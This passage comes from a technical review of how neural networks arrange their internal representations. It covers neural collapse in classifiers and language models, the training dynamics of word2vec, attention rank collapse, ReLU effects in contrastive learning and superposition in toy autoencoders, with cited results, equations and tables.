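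The simplex remains a local optimum, and the starting weights help determine which arrangement training reaches. In deep networks with small starting weights, stronger directions grow disproportionately fast, as Jing and colleagues found for contrastive learning, so small initial differences in strength can lead to a low-rank arrangement. Wide layers counteract this because, with random starting weights, the scores in a very wide network first move almost exactly towards the simplex, and the simplex's directions therefore start out nearly equal in strength. The detailed analysis of training assumes specially structured starting weights and a number of classes that is a power of two, but Garrod and colleagues saw similar behaviour in simulations with small random starting weights.

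They also tested the prediction on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using a ResNet followed by extra ReLU layers. The effective rank of the average class scores fell with more extra layers and generally rose with wider ones. Most of Papyan and colleagues' networks had residual connections, and VGG, which has none, came least close to collapse. Garrod and colleagues suggest that residual connections may partly explain why neural collapse is so common, which agrees with the 2025 theorem.

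### What remains within a class

If all images in a class had identical features, the last layer would contain no information about an image except its label. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested whether this happens. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, trained an 18-layer ResNet on the merged labels, and confirmed that its features approached a simplex with five corners.

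Each merged class still consisted of two separate clusters, which matched the original classes. Yang and colleagues recovered these classes by reducing the features to two dimensions and splitting each merged class in two with a clustering algorithm. They then trained a linear classifier on the frozen features with the recovered labels. It reached 93% accuracy on the ten-class test set, about the same as the network achieved when trained on the original labels. If the features had encoded only the merged labels, accuracy could not have exceeded 50%. However, the procedure relied on knowing that each merged class had two parts, and the researchers chose the best match between clusters and class names.

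Collapse and fine structure are compatible because the measures of collapse compare variances. Suppose the merged classes are about one unit apart, and each contains two clusters at $+0.01$ and $-0.01$ with a scatter of 0.001. The variance within a merged class is then about 0.0001, which looks like complete collapse, but the distance between the clusters is 20 times their scatter. A linear classifier with large weights can therefore separate them. The direction between the clusters would barely affect the effective rank, although it is the only one that separates the two original classes.

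The clusters remained after 1,000 epochs. How clear they are depends on the data and the network. When Yang and colleagues trained on the 20 natural groups of CIFAR-100, bicycles and motorcycles overlapped but stayed apart from buses and trains. The classes separated much better when they were grouped at random. On the merged CIFAR-10 labels, DenseNet also showed the fine structure, but VGG did not.

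### Does collapse help on new images?

Papyan and colleagues argue that collapse improves generalisation, based on a comparison within each training run. Test accuracy was higher at the end of training than when training error first reached zero in 18 of the 21 combinations, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points. The three exceptions include two of the three ImageNet networks, where ResNet fell from 65.4% to 64.5% and DenseNet from 65.0% to 62.4%. The networks also became harder to fool with small, deliberately chosen changes to an image. The comparison can't show that collapse caused the gains, because other things change late in training, including the learning rate, which the researchers lowered twice in each run.

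Garrod and colleagues compared 45 networks that were fully trained on MNIST but had different final geometries. Networks with a lower effective rank tended to generalise worse, and collapsed networks generalised best. This avoids comparing a network with a less-trained version of itself, but the networks also differed in depth or width, either of which could affect accuracy directly.

Collapse may not be enough for good generalisation. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which collapse occurred even with random labels, where there is nothing to generalise. Mixon and colleagues claim only that the even spacing of the class means helps the classifier get new images right if their features already land near the right class mean.

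Researchers disagree about whether new images land there. According to Yang and colleagues, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) concluded that collapse occurs on the training set but not on the test set, while Galanti, György and Hutter (2021) found that it extends to test images and even to new classes. Papyan and colleagues found that the network's predictions on test images increasingly agreed with the nearest-centre rule, but this is limited evidence because the network and the rule can assign an image to the same wrong class.

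Transfer to a new task depends as much on the variation within classes as on the distance between them. A task that divides an original class into finer categories depends entirely on the variation within that class. The merged-label experiment shows that a ResNet can keep enough of that variation for nearly full accuracy, but the VGG result means we can't assume this for every architecture.

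## Collapse and dominant directions in language models

A language model learns to predict the next word, so its training is a classification problem with tens of thousands of classes. Neural collapse only partly describes this training. Theory is much more developed for word embeddings, an older and simpler way of learning from text. Word2vec, a widely used method, gives each word one vector. Training raises the inner product of two vectors when their words occur near each other, and lowers it for pairs of words drawn at random. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) derives which directions such a model learns, and when, for a close approximation of the word2vec loss.

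Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$, $P_{ij}$ the frequency with which words $i$ and $j$ occur together, and $x=w_i^\top w_j$ the inner product of their vectors. For small $x$, the pair contributes $P_{ij}(x^2/4-x)+P_iP_j(x^2/4+x)$ to the loss, up to a constant factor. Completing the square turns this into

$$\frac{P_{ij}+P_iP_j}{4}\,(x-M_{ij})^2+\text{const},\qquad M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)} .$$

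The target $M_{ij}$ is 0 if the two words occur independently, 1 if they occur together three times as often as expected by chance, and −2 if they never occur together. The exact word2vec loss has a different target, the logarithm of $P_{ij}/P_iP_j$, called the pointwise mutual information (PMI). The PMI is 1.10 in the second case and minus infinity in the third.

Word2vec skips many occurrences of frequent words. Karkada and colleagues imitate this by weighting the loss so that the squared error of every word pair counts equally. The loss is then proportional to $\|WW^\top-M\|^2$, where the rows of $W$ are the word vectors. If the vectors have $d$ coordinates, $WW^\top$ has rank at most $d$, so the best solution uses the $d$ leading eigenvectors of $M$, provided their eigenvalues are positive. From small random weights, the variance along each eigenvector follows the same sigmoid as a mode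 in a deep linear network and levels off at the eigenvalue. The model therefore learns the eigenvectors one after another, and a large model stopped early has the same embeddings as a small one trained to the end. The derivation makes no assumptions about the text, although the step from random to aligned starting weights is informal.

The order in which a language model learns directions depends on the loss as well as the training text. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows that, in a simplified model of next-token prediction, reweighting a squared loss makes the model learn all directions at the same time.

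Karkada and colleagues compared the approximation with word2vec on 2 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200-dimensional embeddings. The benchmark consists of analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?"

| Source of the embeddings | Analogies solved |
|---|---|
| Word2vec | 68.0% |
| Gradient descent on the approximate loss | 65.1% |
| Leading eigenvectors of $M$ | 66.3% |
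| Low-rank approximation of PMI, negative entries set to zero | 50.6% |
| Low-rank approximation of PMI | 8.4% |

PMI does badly because its huge negative entries for word pairs that rarely occur together take up most of the available rank. The leading components of the embeddings are easy to interpret. The words closest to the first are personal names, those closest to the second concern government, and those closest to the third concern geography. By the hundredth component, no theme is recognisable. As in linear autoencoders, the individual coordinates of the embeddings have no meaning. Word2vec trains two vectors for each word, but the theory covers only one.

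### Analogies from a few directions

Analogies work when differences such as man − woman and king − queen are nearly the same vector. Karkada and colleagues found that a few leading eigenvectors account for most of such a difference. For each type of relation, they collected about 30 differences and computed the spectrum of their inner products. It had one large eigenvalue, corresponding to the direction the differences share, and a band of smaller eigenvalues that looked like the spectrum of random noise.

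As the model learns more directions, the ratio of the large eigenvalue to the average first grows and then shrinks, because later directions add more noise than signal. Accuracy doesn't always fall with this ratio, because the extra dimensions also move the wrong words further away, so the right word can remain the nearest one.

Korchinski, Bahri and Karkada (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain why the analogies survive even after removing from the text every word pair that is an instance of the relation, such as king with queen. The structure must then come from how each word appears with the rest of the vocabulary.

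### Words that play the same role

The matrix $M$ also implies that interchangeable words get the same vector. Each entry of an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ satisfies $v_i=\frac1\lambda\sum_j M_{ij}v_j$, so two words with identical rows in $M$ have identical entries in every eigenvector the model uses. This holds even if one word is much rarer, because $M_{ij}$ depends only on the ratio of $P_{ij}$ to $P_iP_j$.

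Laurent, von Brecht and Bresson (2024) found in *Feature Collapse* that frequency matters more when the training signal comes from labels. They invented a language of 1,200 words, each belonging to one of three concepts: vegetables, dairy and meat. Each of 1,000 classes is a fixed sequence of 15 concepts, and a sentence in that class replaces each concept with a random word from that concept. The network looks up a 100-dimensional vector for each word and applies a linear classifier to all 15 vectors. The training data contains five sentences per class and doesn't label the words by concept.

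When all words were equally common, test accuracy was 100%. The word vectors had collapsed to three points at the corners of an equilateral triangle, with singular values of 34.9, 34.7 and 0.001. Neural collapse produces the same shape from class labels, but here no label identifies a concept. Instead, the network learned the three groups because treating words in the same group alike helps with all 1,000 classes.

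In real text, a few words are very common and most are rare. Laurent and colleagues repeated the experiment with the $i$-th word of each concept $i$ times rarer than the first. The vectors of a concept still pointed the same way, but common words had longer vectors than rare ones. With five sentences per class, test accuracy fell to 45%. If the five training sentences happened to have rare words in one position and common words in another, the classifier learned different weights for the two positions, even if both required a vegetable. Layer normalisation, which removes these differences in length, restored the three points and an accuracy of 100%. Training on 500 sentences per class also restored the accuracy without layer normalisation, because the mix of common and rare words then evens out.

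### Why next-token prediction is an unusual classification task

Modern language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They compute a feature vector for the context, meaning all the preceding text, and multiply it by each token's weight vector to score that token as the next one. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists four conditions for neural collapse that this setting violates, and tests how much of the collapse still occurs in models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

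One obstacle is that a simplex of $C$ class means needs $C-1$ dimensions, but TinyStories contains 29,233 different tokens and the widest network in the study had 1,024 dimensions. The classes are also very unequal in size. A token occurs about 16,000 times on average, with a standard deviation of more than 32,000.

A deeper problem is that different tokens can follow the same context. More than half of the text sequences start with "Once upon a time", and only three quarters of these continue with a comma. The network computes the same feature vector for identical contexts, whatever comes next, so this vector counts towards the means for both the comma and other tokens. The best possible prediction gives the comma a probability of 75%, and the average loss at this point in the text can't fall below 0.56 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information). Contexts in which a comma is certain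 need different features, so the features that precede commas can't all be the same.

Finally, language models rarely train for more than a few passes through their data, whereas Papyan and colleagues kept training their classifiers long after the classifiers had fitted every label.

### What Wu and Papyan found

Wu and Papyan trained 230 transformers with 3.4 to 205 million parameters. In larger networks and after longer training, the features before each token became less scattered relative to the distances between the tokens' mean features. These means also spread more evenly over a sphere, which is the natural substitute for a simplex when there are too few dimensions to form one. The predicted token more often matched the token whose mean was nearest. Self-duality, the alignment of the classifier's weights with the means, did not develop.

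The result for scatter is hard to interpret because Wu and Papyan divided the variance by the fourth power of the distance between class means, while the usual measure divides by the square. If all features become ten times larger, the usual measure stays the same, but theirs falls by a factor of 100. The class means did grow with width and training, so some of the apparent collapse may come from that growth.

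All the trends accompanied lower validation loss, as expected, since larger and longer-trained networks generally perform better. To hold size constant, Wu and Papyan trained 21 copies of one two-layer network on differently shuffled data and correlated each property with validation loss.

| Property | Share of variation in loss explained ($R^2$) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Low scatter within classes | 0.19 | 0.0485 |
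| Equal lengths of class means | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| Equal angles between class means | 0.22 | 0.032 |
| Even spread over the sphere | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
| Self-duality | 0.32 | 0.006 |
| Equal degree of alignment across classes | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Agreement with the nearest class mean | 0.49 | 0.0001 |

With seven tests, a cautious significance threshold is about 0.007 rather than 0.05. Three properties meet this threshold, but the reduced scatter that defines collapse does not. All 21 networks are small and were trained with one pass through the data, so the link may not hold for larger models.

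### An average angle that proves nothing

Researchers have sometimes taken an average cosine of $-1/(C-1)$ between class means as evidence of a simplex. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, points out that centring alone produces this value. The earlier derivation of the simplex cosine holds for any $C$ vectors of equal length that sum to zero. Four such vectors can look very different:

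| Four vectors of equal length that sum to zero | Cosines between pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex (a tetrahedron) | six of −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Corners of a square | two of −1, four of 0 | −1/3 |
| Two opposite points, each used twice | two of 1, four of −1 | −1/3 |

In the last arrangement, two pairs of classes have merged, yet the average is unchanged. The equal-length condition is necessary, since the numbers 3, −1, −1 and −1 on a line sum to zero but have an average cosine of 0. An average near $-1/(C-1)$ therefore shows at most that the lengths are similar, and evidence for a simplex must come from how much the cosines vary. By that standard, Wu and Papyan's networks were not approaching a simplex, because the relative variation of the cosines grew with network size. Abrahao withdrew his simplex claims that had relied on the average.

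### Where the variance goes

Abrahao also measured how much of the feature variance in real language models is due to classes. He ran 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles and recorded their features shortly before the output. He grouped tokens into ten broad categories by clustering their mean features, then split the total variance exactly into three parts: the scatter among contexts that precede the same token, the scatter of token means within a category, and the scatter of the category means.

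| Model | Contexts before the same token | Tokens within a category | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 82.5% | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 88.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| GPT-2 Small | 90.5% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8% | 3.6% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7% | 7.9% | 7.4% |

Full neural collapse would reduce the first column to zero. Outside GPT-2 XL, it lies between 79% and 91%, and the categories account for only 4% to 12%. No family shows a consistent trend with size, and the proportions barely change when the analysis covers 25,000 tokens instead of about 500. The number of categories affects the split between the second and third columns but not the first column, so the main finding doesn't depend on how the tokens are grouped.

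The category means shouldn't form a regular simplex either, if weight decay works as it does in Abrahao's theory. Suppose one category contains 10 tokens and another 100. Shifting a category's average weight vector means shifting the weights of all its tokens, so the same shift adds ten times as much to the weight-decay penalty for the larger category. Only the difference between the two averages affects the choice between the categories, and the penalty is lowest when the small category's average shifts by 10/11 of that difference and the large one's shifts by 1/11 in the opposite direction.

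Abrahao tested 24 combinations of trained model, data and grouping, and in all of them categories with more tokens tended to have shorter average weights. The effect was much weaker than the theory predicts. He didn't train any models without weight decay, so something other than weight decay could have caused it.

### An information floor

Some variance among contexts has to remain, and Abrahao proves a lower limit for a category of two tokens, such as "he" and "she". Let $q$ be the probability of "he", given that one of the two comes next. The model obtains $q$ by applying the logistic function to a margin $u^\top h$, where $h$ is the feature vector and $u$ the difference between the two tokens' weights. If $q$ varies with the context, so must the margin, and therefore the features:

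$$D\ \ge\ \frac{16\,\bar q\,(1-\bar q)\,I}{\|u\|^2} .$$

Here $D$ is the total variance of the features in this category, $\bar q$ is the average of $q$, and $I$ is the information that the context gives the model about which of the two tokens to predict. The factor 16 appears because the slope of the logistic function is at most ¼, so changing the probability by a given amount requires changing the margin by at least four times as much.

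Suppose $q$ is 0.9 in half of the contexts and 0.1 in the other half. Then $I$ is 0.37 nats, and the theorem requires a margin variance of at least 1.5. The actual margins are 2.2 and −2.2, with a variance of 4.8. If $u$ has length 2, the features need a variance of at least 0.37. Larger classifier weights would lower this limit, so the theorem rules out complete collapse but still allows a network to come very close.

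The limit explains little of the variance in real models. For 286 pairs of tokens in four models, the median margin variance was 21 times the required minimum. Every pair satisfied the inequality, but since the inequality is proved, this only checks the measurements. Abrahao also found that across categories, the token means lie further apart where the context gives more information about which token to choose. The rank correlation was between 0.58 and 0.85 for groupings with more than ten categories. Information computed from one model also predicted the scatter in another, so the pattern isn't an artefact of computing both from the same network.

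The total variance within a category, which is the quantity in the theorem, showed no such relation. Abrahao interprets the variance among contexts as stored information, and he has good evidence for that interpretation in the second column of the table. The 79% to 91% in the first column could hold information about later words or other possible next tokens, but his measurements don't identify what it contains.

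### Structure that appears before collapse

Ambiguity can't fully explain why language models keep meaningful structure. Short contexts recur with different continuations, but a context of several hundred tokens almost never appears twice, so in practice it has a single correct label. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) ask why the features then don't end up equally far apart, even though neural collapse predicts that they will.

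Researchers trained transformers on artificial languages in which every context is unique. In the simplest language, an input consists of an identification number, a shade of red or blue, and a variant of one of four shapes. The label is the combination of color and shape, such as "red circle", and nothing in the labels indicates that red circles resemble red squares. Early in training, the similarity between two feature vectors nevertheless matched the number of attributes their inputs shared, almost perfectly in some models. After thousands of passes through the data, this pattern weakened and the feature vectors for the eight labels moved towards a simplex.

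The two arrangements have different spectra. If similarity equals the number of shared attributes, the eigenvalues for the eight centred label means are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 2 : 2 : 0 : 0 : 0, with the largest for colour and the next three for shape, and the participation ratio is 3.6. A simplex has seven equal eigenvalues and a participation ratio of 7. The network first represents colour and shape separately, then later adds the three dimensions specific to combinations of the two.

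An unconstrained features model can't show the early stage because each example has its own vector that can move freely. In a real network, examples that contain the same word share weights, so a gradient step on one also moves the others. Zhao and colleagues reproduced the whole sequence in a model that adds up word vectors and rescales the sum to length one, with no attention or hidden layers. Without the rescaling, the model kept the semantic arrangement to the end.

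Collapse was less complete in the other two languages. One had a simple grammar with unequal word frequencies, and the features learned from it retained some irregular similarities. In the other, the relevant word depended on a nested sentence structure, and narrow networks kept much of the semantic arrangement. All of these networks were trained on the same examples many times. Zhao and colleagues leave open what happens when the data are always new, which is closer to how language models are trained.

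Saved checkpoints of the public Pythia models provide some evidence. Abrahao found that the categories' share of the variance started at about 3%, jumped between training steps 32 and 64, and peaked at 15% to 21% within the first 512 steps. By steps 4,000 to 32,000, it had fallen to about 6%. This rise and fall resembles the pattern in the artificial languages, but in four of six model sizes the share later rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. Pythia-1B showed no such recovery.

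The rise late in training could be an artefact, since Abrahao defined the categories by clustering the features of the final checkpoint. But parts of speech don't depend on any checkpoint, and their share in another model, OLMo-2-1B, followed the same pattern, peaking at 12.8%, falling to 5.0% and recovering to 8.4%. The recovery therefore seems real, although its cause is unknown.

### How attention draws tokens together

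Besides the collapse across different contexts discussed so far, collapse can also affect the tokens within one text as they pass through a transformer. In an attention layer, each token's new vector is a weighted average of the vectors of all the tokens it can see, usually after a linear transformation. The weights come from inner products between tokens. This averaging makes the vectors more alike with each layer.

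Two tokens with one number each, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are enough to show how fast this happens. Let the attention score between two tokens be the product of their numbers, and let $\delta=x_1-x_2$. The first token then gives itself the weight $\sigma(x_1\delta)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and the second token gives the first the weight $\sigma(x_2\delta)$. After one layer the difference is

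$$\delta'=\delta\,\big[\sigma(x_1\delta)-\sigma(x_2\delta)\big]\approx\tfrac14\,\delta^3 .$$

The more alike the tokens are, the more evenly attention weights them, and the more alike they become. Starting from $x_1=0.5$ and $x_2=-0.5$, the difference between the tokens is about 0.24 after one layer, 0.004 after two and 0.00000001 after three. In 2021, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas proved in *Attention Is Not All You Need* that networks made only of attention layers behave this way in general. They call this rank collapse because the matrix of token vectors approaches rank one, with all rows equal. In this report's terms, this is complete collapse, since the centred vectors vanish.

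Real transformers avoid this mainly through skip (residual) connections. With a skip connection, the difference in the example becomes $\delta+\delta'$, which doesn't shrink. Dong and colleagues found that the layers that process each token separately also slow the collapse, while layer normalisation doesn't prevent it. The lasting collapses in *Force without transmission*, the 2026 study of networks with very weak skip connections, fit this account. We can conclude little from the theorem about ordinary transformers, whose skip connections have full strength.

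### A few directions dominate the activations

The features of language models are far from isotropic, even with skip connections. In 2019, Ethayarajh compared the vectors of randomly chosen words in three language models and found that they pointed in similar directions in nearly every layer. In the last layer of GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between random words was close to 1.

Features can have a high average cosine and still vary in many dimensions. Suppose a layer has 768 coordinates, of which 767 vary independently with mean zero and variance 1, while the last is always 100. The cosine between two random vectors is about $10{,}000/10{,}767\approx0.93$. The constant doesn't affect the covariance matrix, which has a participation ratio of 767. Subtracting the mean brings the average cosine down to about zero. Raw cosines and a covariance spectrum can therefore seem to contradict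 each other because the cosines depend on the mean and the covariance doesn't.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reported that a handful of activations in many models are thousands of times larger than typical. They occur in fixed coordinates and only on certain tokens, often the first in a text, and their values are nearly the same whatever the text is about. Setting them to zero ruins the model's predictions, but replacing them with their average value does almost no harm. They work like a learned constant and draw attention towards the tokens where they occur.

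Suppose the last coordinate in the example is instead 1,000 at one token in every 512 and zero at the rest. Its variance is about 1,950, more than twice the combined variance of the other 767 coordinates, and the participation ratio is 1.9. Without those tokens, the ratio is 767. A measured dimension of two could therefore be a poor description of almost every token.

Abrahao's relation between information and token means held in the final layer of three of the four models he examined, but failed in GPT-2, where a few extreme coordinates dominate that layer. He also treats GPT-2 XL as a special case because its category means lie almost on one line. This may be why its shares differ so much from those of the other 13 models.

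### The spectrum over the course of training

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tracks the effective rank of representations in Pythia and OLMo models through training. Pretraining had three phases. The rank first dropped sharply, then rose for a long time while the models got better at reproducing short word sequences from their training data. In the third phase, the variance concentrated again in the leading directions, and performance on other tasks improved.

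The drop, rise and renewed concentration resemble the reverse of the category share's course. Broad categories could take up more of the variance when few dimensions are in use and lose some of it as the rank rises. This is a conjecture, since Abrahao has not yet compared the two measurements on the same checkpoints.

Post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant or improves its reasoning, raised the rank in some cases and lowered it in others. The rank rose when Li and colleagues trained models on example answers or on people's preferences between answers. These models did better on data similar to the post-training data but became less robust on other data. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers lowered the rank, and the models' answers became less varied. Rank had no simple or consistent relationship with performance, which was also true of the reinforcement-learning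 agents that Gulcehre and colleagues studied.

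## What nonlinear networks learn beyond principal components

Linear theory predicts word embeddings well, but it underestimates how many directions contrastive learning keeps. With fixed pair weights, a deep linear network keeps only the leading eigenvector of the contrastive covariance, whereas real networks keep many directions. The ReLU, along with the changing pair weights, may help explain the difference. Tian examined the ReLU in the same paper as the linear result.

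### One ReLU unit, one component

Tian analysed a network with two layers and a ReLU between them, and he needed strong assumptions about the data. He assumed that every input is a positive multiple of one of several perpendicular directions, called components, and that the two views of an input differ only in length.

With such data, a hidden unit outputs zero on a component whether its weight for that component is negative or zero, so we need to consider only nonnegative weights. While the weights stay nonnegative, the ReLU changes nothing and the network follows the linear equations. The only difference from a linear network is that a weight that reaches zero stays there.

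Suppose two components are equally common and have length one, and the two views are identical. With equal pair weights, a hidden unit with weights $(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$ has an output variance of $\tfrac14(\cos\theta-\sin\theta)^2$, and training increases this variance. If $\theta$ starts at 30 degrees, it shrinks. A linear unit would continue to −45 degrees, where its weights are $(0.71,-0.71)$, the leading eigenvector. A ReLU unit stops at 0 degrees, with weights $(1,0)$, and responds only to the first component. A ReLU unit that starts at 60 degrees ends at 90 degrees and responds only to the second component.

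Tian proves that a single ReLU unit always converges to one component, and that the starting weights determine which. It can be a rare one. If three components have frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, units that respond to only one of them have output variances of 0.24, 0.21 and 0.09, respectively. All three are local maxima, because a unit's output variance falls when it starts to respond to a second component.

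Several units can hold different components, so the weight matrix can have a rank above one. The theorem is weaker here, stating only that at every local optimum with positive energy, either all units hold the same component or the rank is greater than one. In the example with two components, two units reach the same energy whether they hold different components or both hold the first. Diversity therefore has no energy advantage in this case and can arise only from different starting weights.

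### Many local optima

Tian (2022), in *Understanding the Role of Nonlinearity in Training Dynamics of Contrastive Learning*, relaxed the assumption that inputs contain only one component. He started with a single layer in which each unit's weight vector has length one, so the units don't affect one another. A ReLU unit with weights $w$ passes on an input $x$ only if $w^\top x > 0$. Let $A(w)$ be the contrastive covariance of the inputs after replacing all others with zero. The unit adds $\tfrac12w^\top A(w)\,w$ to the energy.

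The matrix $A$ does not depend on the weights for a linear unit, but for a ReLU unit it changes with their direction. Training a ReLU unit can stop at any direction that is the leading eigenvector of the $A$ computed at that direction, and there may be many such directions.

In one of Tian's examples, each input is a sum of independent patterns, $x=\sum_m y_mu_m$, where the $u_m$ are perpendicular directions of length one. Each $y_m$ takes a high value with probability $q$ and a low value otherwise, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. The input covariance is then the identity, so PCA has no reason to prefer one direction to another. But for a ReLU unit that points along one of the patterns,

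$$A(u_m)=(1-q)^2\,u_mu_m^\top+q\,(I-u_mu_m^\top).$$

If the pattern is present in 10% of inputs, the variance is 0.81 along the pattern and 0.1 in every other direction, so the unit can settle on the pattern. If it is present in half of them, the variances are 0.25 and 0.5, and the pattern is no longer the leading eigenvector. The pattern is the leading eigenvector only when it is present in less than about 38% of inputs, so a ReLU unit can find a pattern that PCA can't, provided the pattern is fairly rare.

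A resting point also has to be stable. Tian proves that a resting point is stable if the gap between the two largest eigenvalues of $A(w)$ exceeds a measure of how quickly the matrix changes as $w$ turns. This measure is small when few inputs lie near the boundary where the unit switches on. Pair weights like those of InfoNCE give a smaller upper bound on the measure than equal weights do, and Tian suggests that this is why InfoNCE did much better than the quadratic loss on CIFAR-10. A smaller upper bound makes additional local optima more plausible but doesn't prove that they exist. The examples also assume equal pair weights, very large batches and no augmentation, although the patterns need only be approximately perpendicular.

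Tian tested the idea on sequences of ten tokens generated from 40 templates. Each template fixes the tokens at five positions and leaves the other five random. Two sequences from the same template form a positive pair. The lower layer of the network has separate units for each position. When the templates used only one token at each position, linear units worked well, and matching them took many more ReLU units. When the templates used several tokens at each position, ReLU units recovered more of them than linear units, especially when there were more units than tokens. Extra linear units hardly helped, because the gradients of all linear units at one position point in the same direction. With three template tokens and 15 units per position, the ReLU weights clearly matched all three tokens.

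The ReLU units also ignored tokens that appeared only at random. According to Tian's analysis, the upper layer makes a unit more likely to settle on a pattern that helps tell whole sequences apart. He proves this only for two kinds of sequence and one unit per position.

The loss also affects which features a network learns. *Contrasting the landscape of contrastive and non-contrastive learning* (2022) studies data built from sparse features, meaning features that are absent from most inputs. Gradient descent on a contrastive loss can recover these features, but with SimSiam or BYOL it can't avoid poor minima unless the network includes a linear predictor.

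### Storing more features than dimensions

In Tian's examples, different units learn different patterns. A nonlinearity can also let a network store several features in the same dimension. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this with a small autoencoder whose inputs are lists of $n$ features. Each feature is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise lies anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. The network compresses the list to $m<n$ numbers and reconstructs it with the same matrix:

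$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b),\qquad L=\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x_i')^2 ,$$

where the loss is summed over the inputs and $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that represents feature $i$.

Without the ReLU, the loss has roughly the form

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-\|W_i\|^2)^2+\sum_{i\neq j}I_j\,(W_i^\top W_j)^2 .$$

The first sum is smallest when every feature has a direction of length one. The second penalizes interference, which arises when two directions aren't perpendicular and one feature changes the reconstruction of the other. A linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions, so it keeps the $m$ most important ones, much as PCA keeps the leading components.

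The ReLU makes some interference harmless. For example, a network with one hidden dimension and two equally important features can store only the first feature, with $W=(1,0)$, and always output the average value for the second. It can instead store both in opposite directions, with $W=(1,-1)$ and no bias, and reconstruct them as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$. If only the first feature is present, a linear network would output $-x_1$ for the second, but the ReLU changes this to the correct value of zero. The same happens with the features swapped, so errors occur only when both are present.

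Let $p=1-S$ be the probability that a feature is present. The average loss is $p/3-p^2/4$ if the network stores one feature and $p^2/3$ if it stores both, so storing both is better when $p$ is below $4/7$.

| Probability that a feature is present | Loss with one feature stored | Loss with both stored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |

The best arrangement also depends on the features' relative importance. At $p=0.5$, storing both features is best only if neither is more than 1.5 times as important as the other. At $p=0.1$, the limit is 17.5 times. At the limit, the best arrangement switches abruptly between storing both features and storing only the more important one, with no intermediate arrangements. Elhage and colleagues found similarly sharp boundaries when they trained ten networks at each combination of sparsity and importance.

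Elhage and colleagues call storing more features than there are dimensions superposition. A network with two dimensions for five features of different importance kept only the two most important when trained on dense data. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. With 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the features formed small groups such as opposite pairs, triangles and tetrahedra. A feature in an opposite pair uses half a dimension, and one in a triangle uses two thirds. Elhage and colleagues think some of this geometry may be specific to the toy model.

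Because of superposition, a low effective rank doesn't mean that a layer contains few features. In the two-feature example, the hidden layer has a rank of one but stores two features, and its only principal component mixes them. If the directions of five equally common, independent features form a regular pentagon in a plane, the activations have the same variance in every direction of that plane, so PCA doesn't find any of the five.

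### When features occur together

The results so far concern independent features, but Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on pairs of features that are always present or absent together. When such a network has room for only one feature of a pair, it stores the pair's principal component, $(a+b)/\sqrt2$, and drops the difference. With three such pairs in two dimensions, the network stored all six features separately when they were present in less than about 5% of inputs. As the features became more common, the pairs merged one after another, and above about 50% the solution was close to PCA.

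In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) argue that correlations matter more than the original account allows, because interference between correlated features can help. Suppose two words always occur together and share one hidden direction, each with a weight of $1/\sqrt2$. The network reconstructs each word as half its own value plus half the other's, which is exactly right. The squared weights sum to 1, compared with 2 if each word had its own direction of length one. If one word appears alone, the network wrongly gives both words a value of ½, although a ReLU with a negative bias can remove small errors of this kind.

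To test this on realistic data, Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of autoencoder on Wikipedia text, using inputs that record which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage. With 200 hidden dimensions, the vectors of related words formed clusters. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but reappeared when training included weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Giving each of the 10,000 words a vector of length one requires squared weights that sum to about 10,000, while a projection onto the 200 leading principal components requires a sum of only 200.

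The toy model and PCA are two ends of a range. In a simulation with 12 features whose correlations form a circle, the ReLU network matched the PCA solution with fewer than six hidden dimensions, arranged the features in opposite pairs with between six and ten, and gave each feature its own dimension with 12. In the Wikipedia network, the vectors for the months of the year lie roughly on a circle, as they do in PCA on the word data. "Christmas" lies in the direction of "December", so the presence of one word helps the network reconstruct the other.

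Other work supports parts of the original account. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that in toy models with 1,000 features, frequent features were more likely to be stored, nearly all features had a length close to 0 or 1, and weight decay changed the amount of superposition. Superposition is easy to detect in all these experiments because researchers know the features, but they don't know a language model's features in advance. Prieto and colleagues point to sparse autoencoders, which find interpretable features in language models, but this is only indirect evidence for the toy model's geometry.

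### Adding numbers with waves

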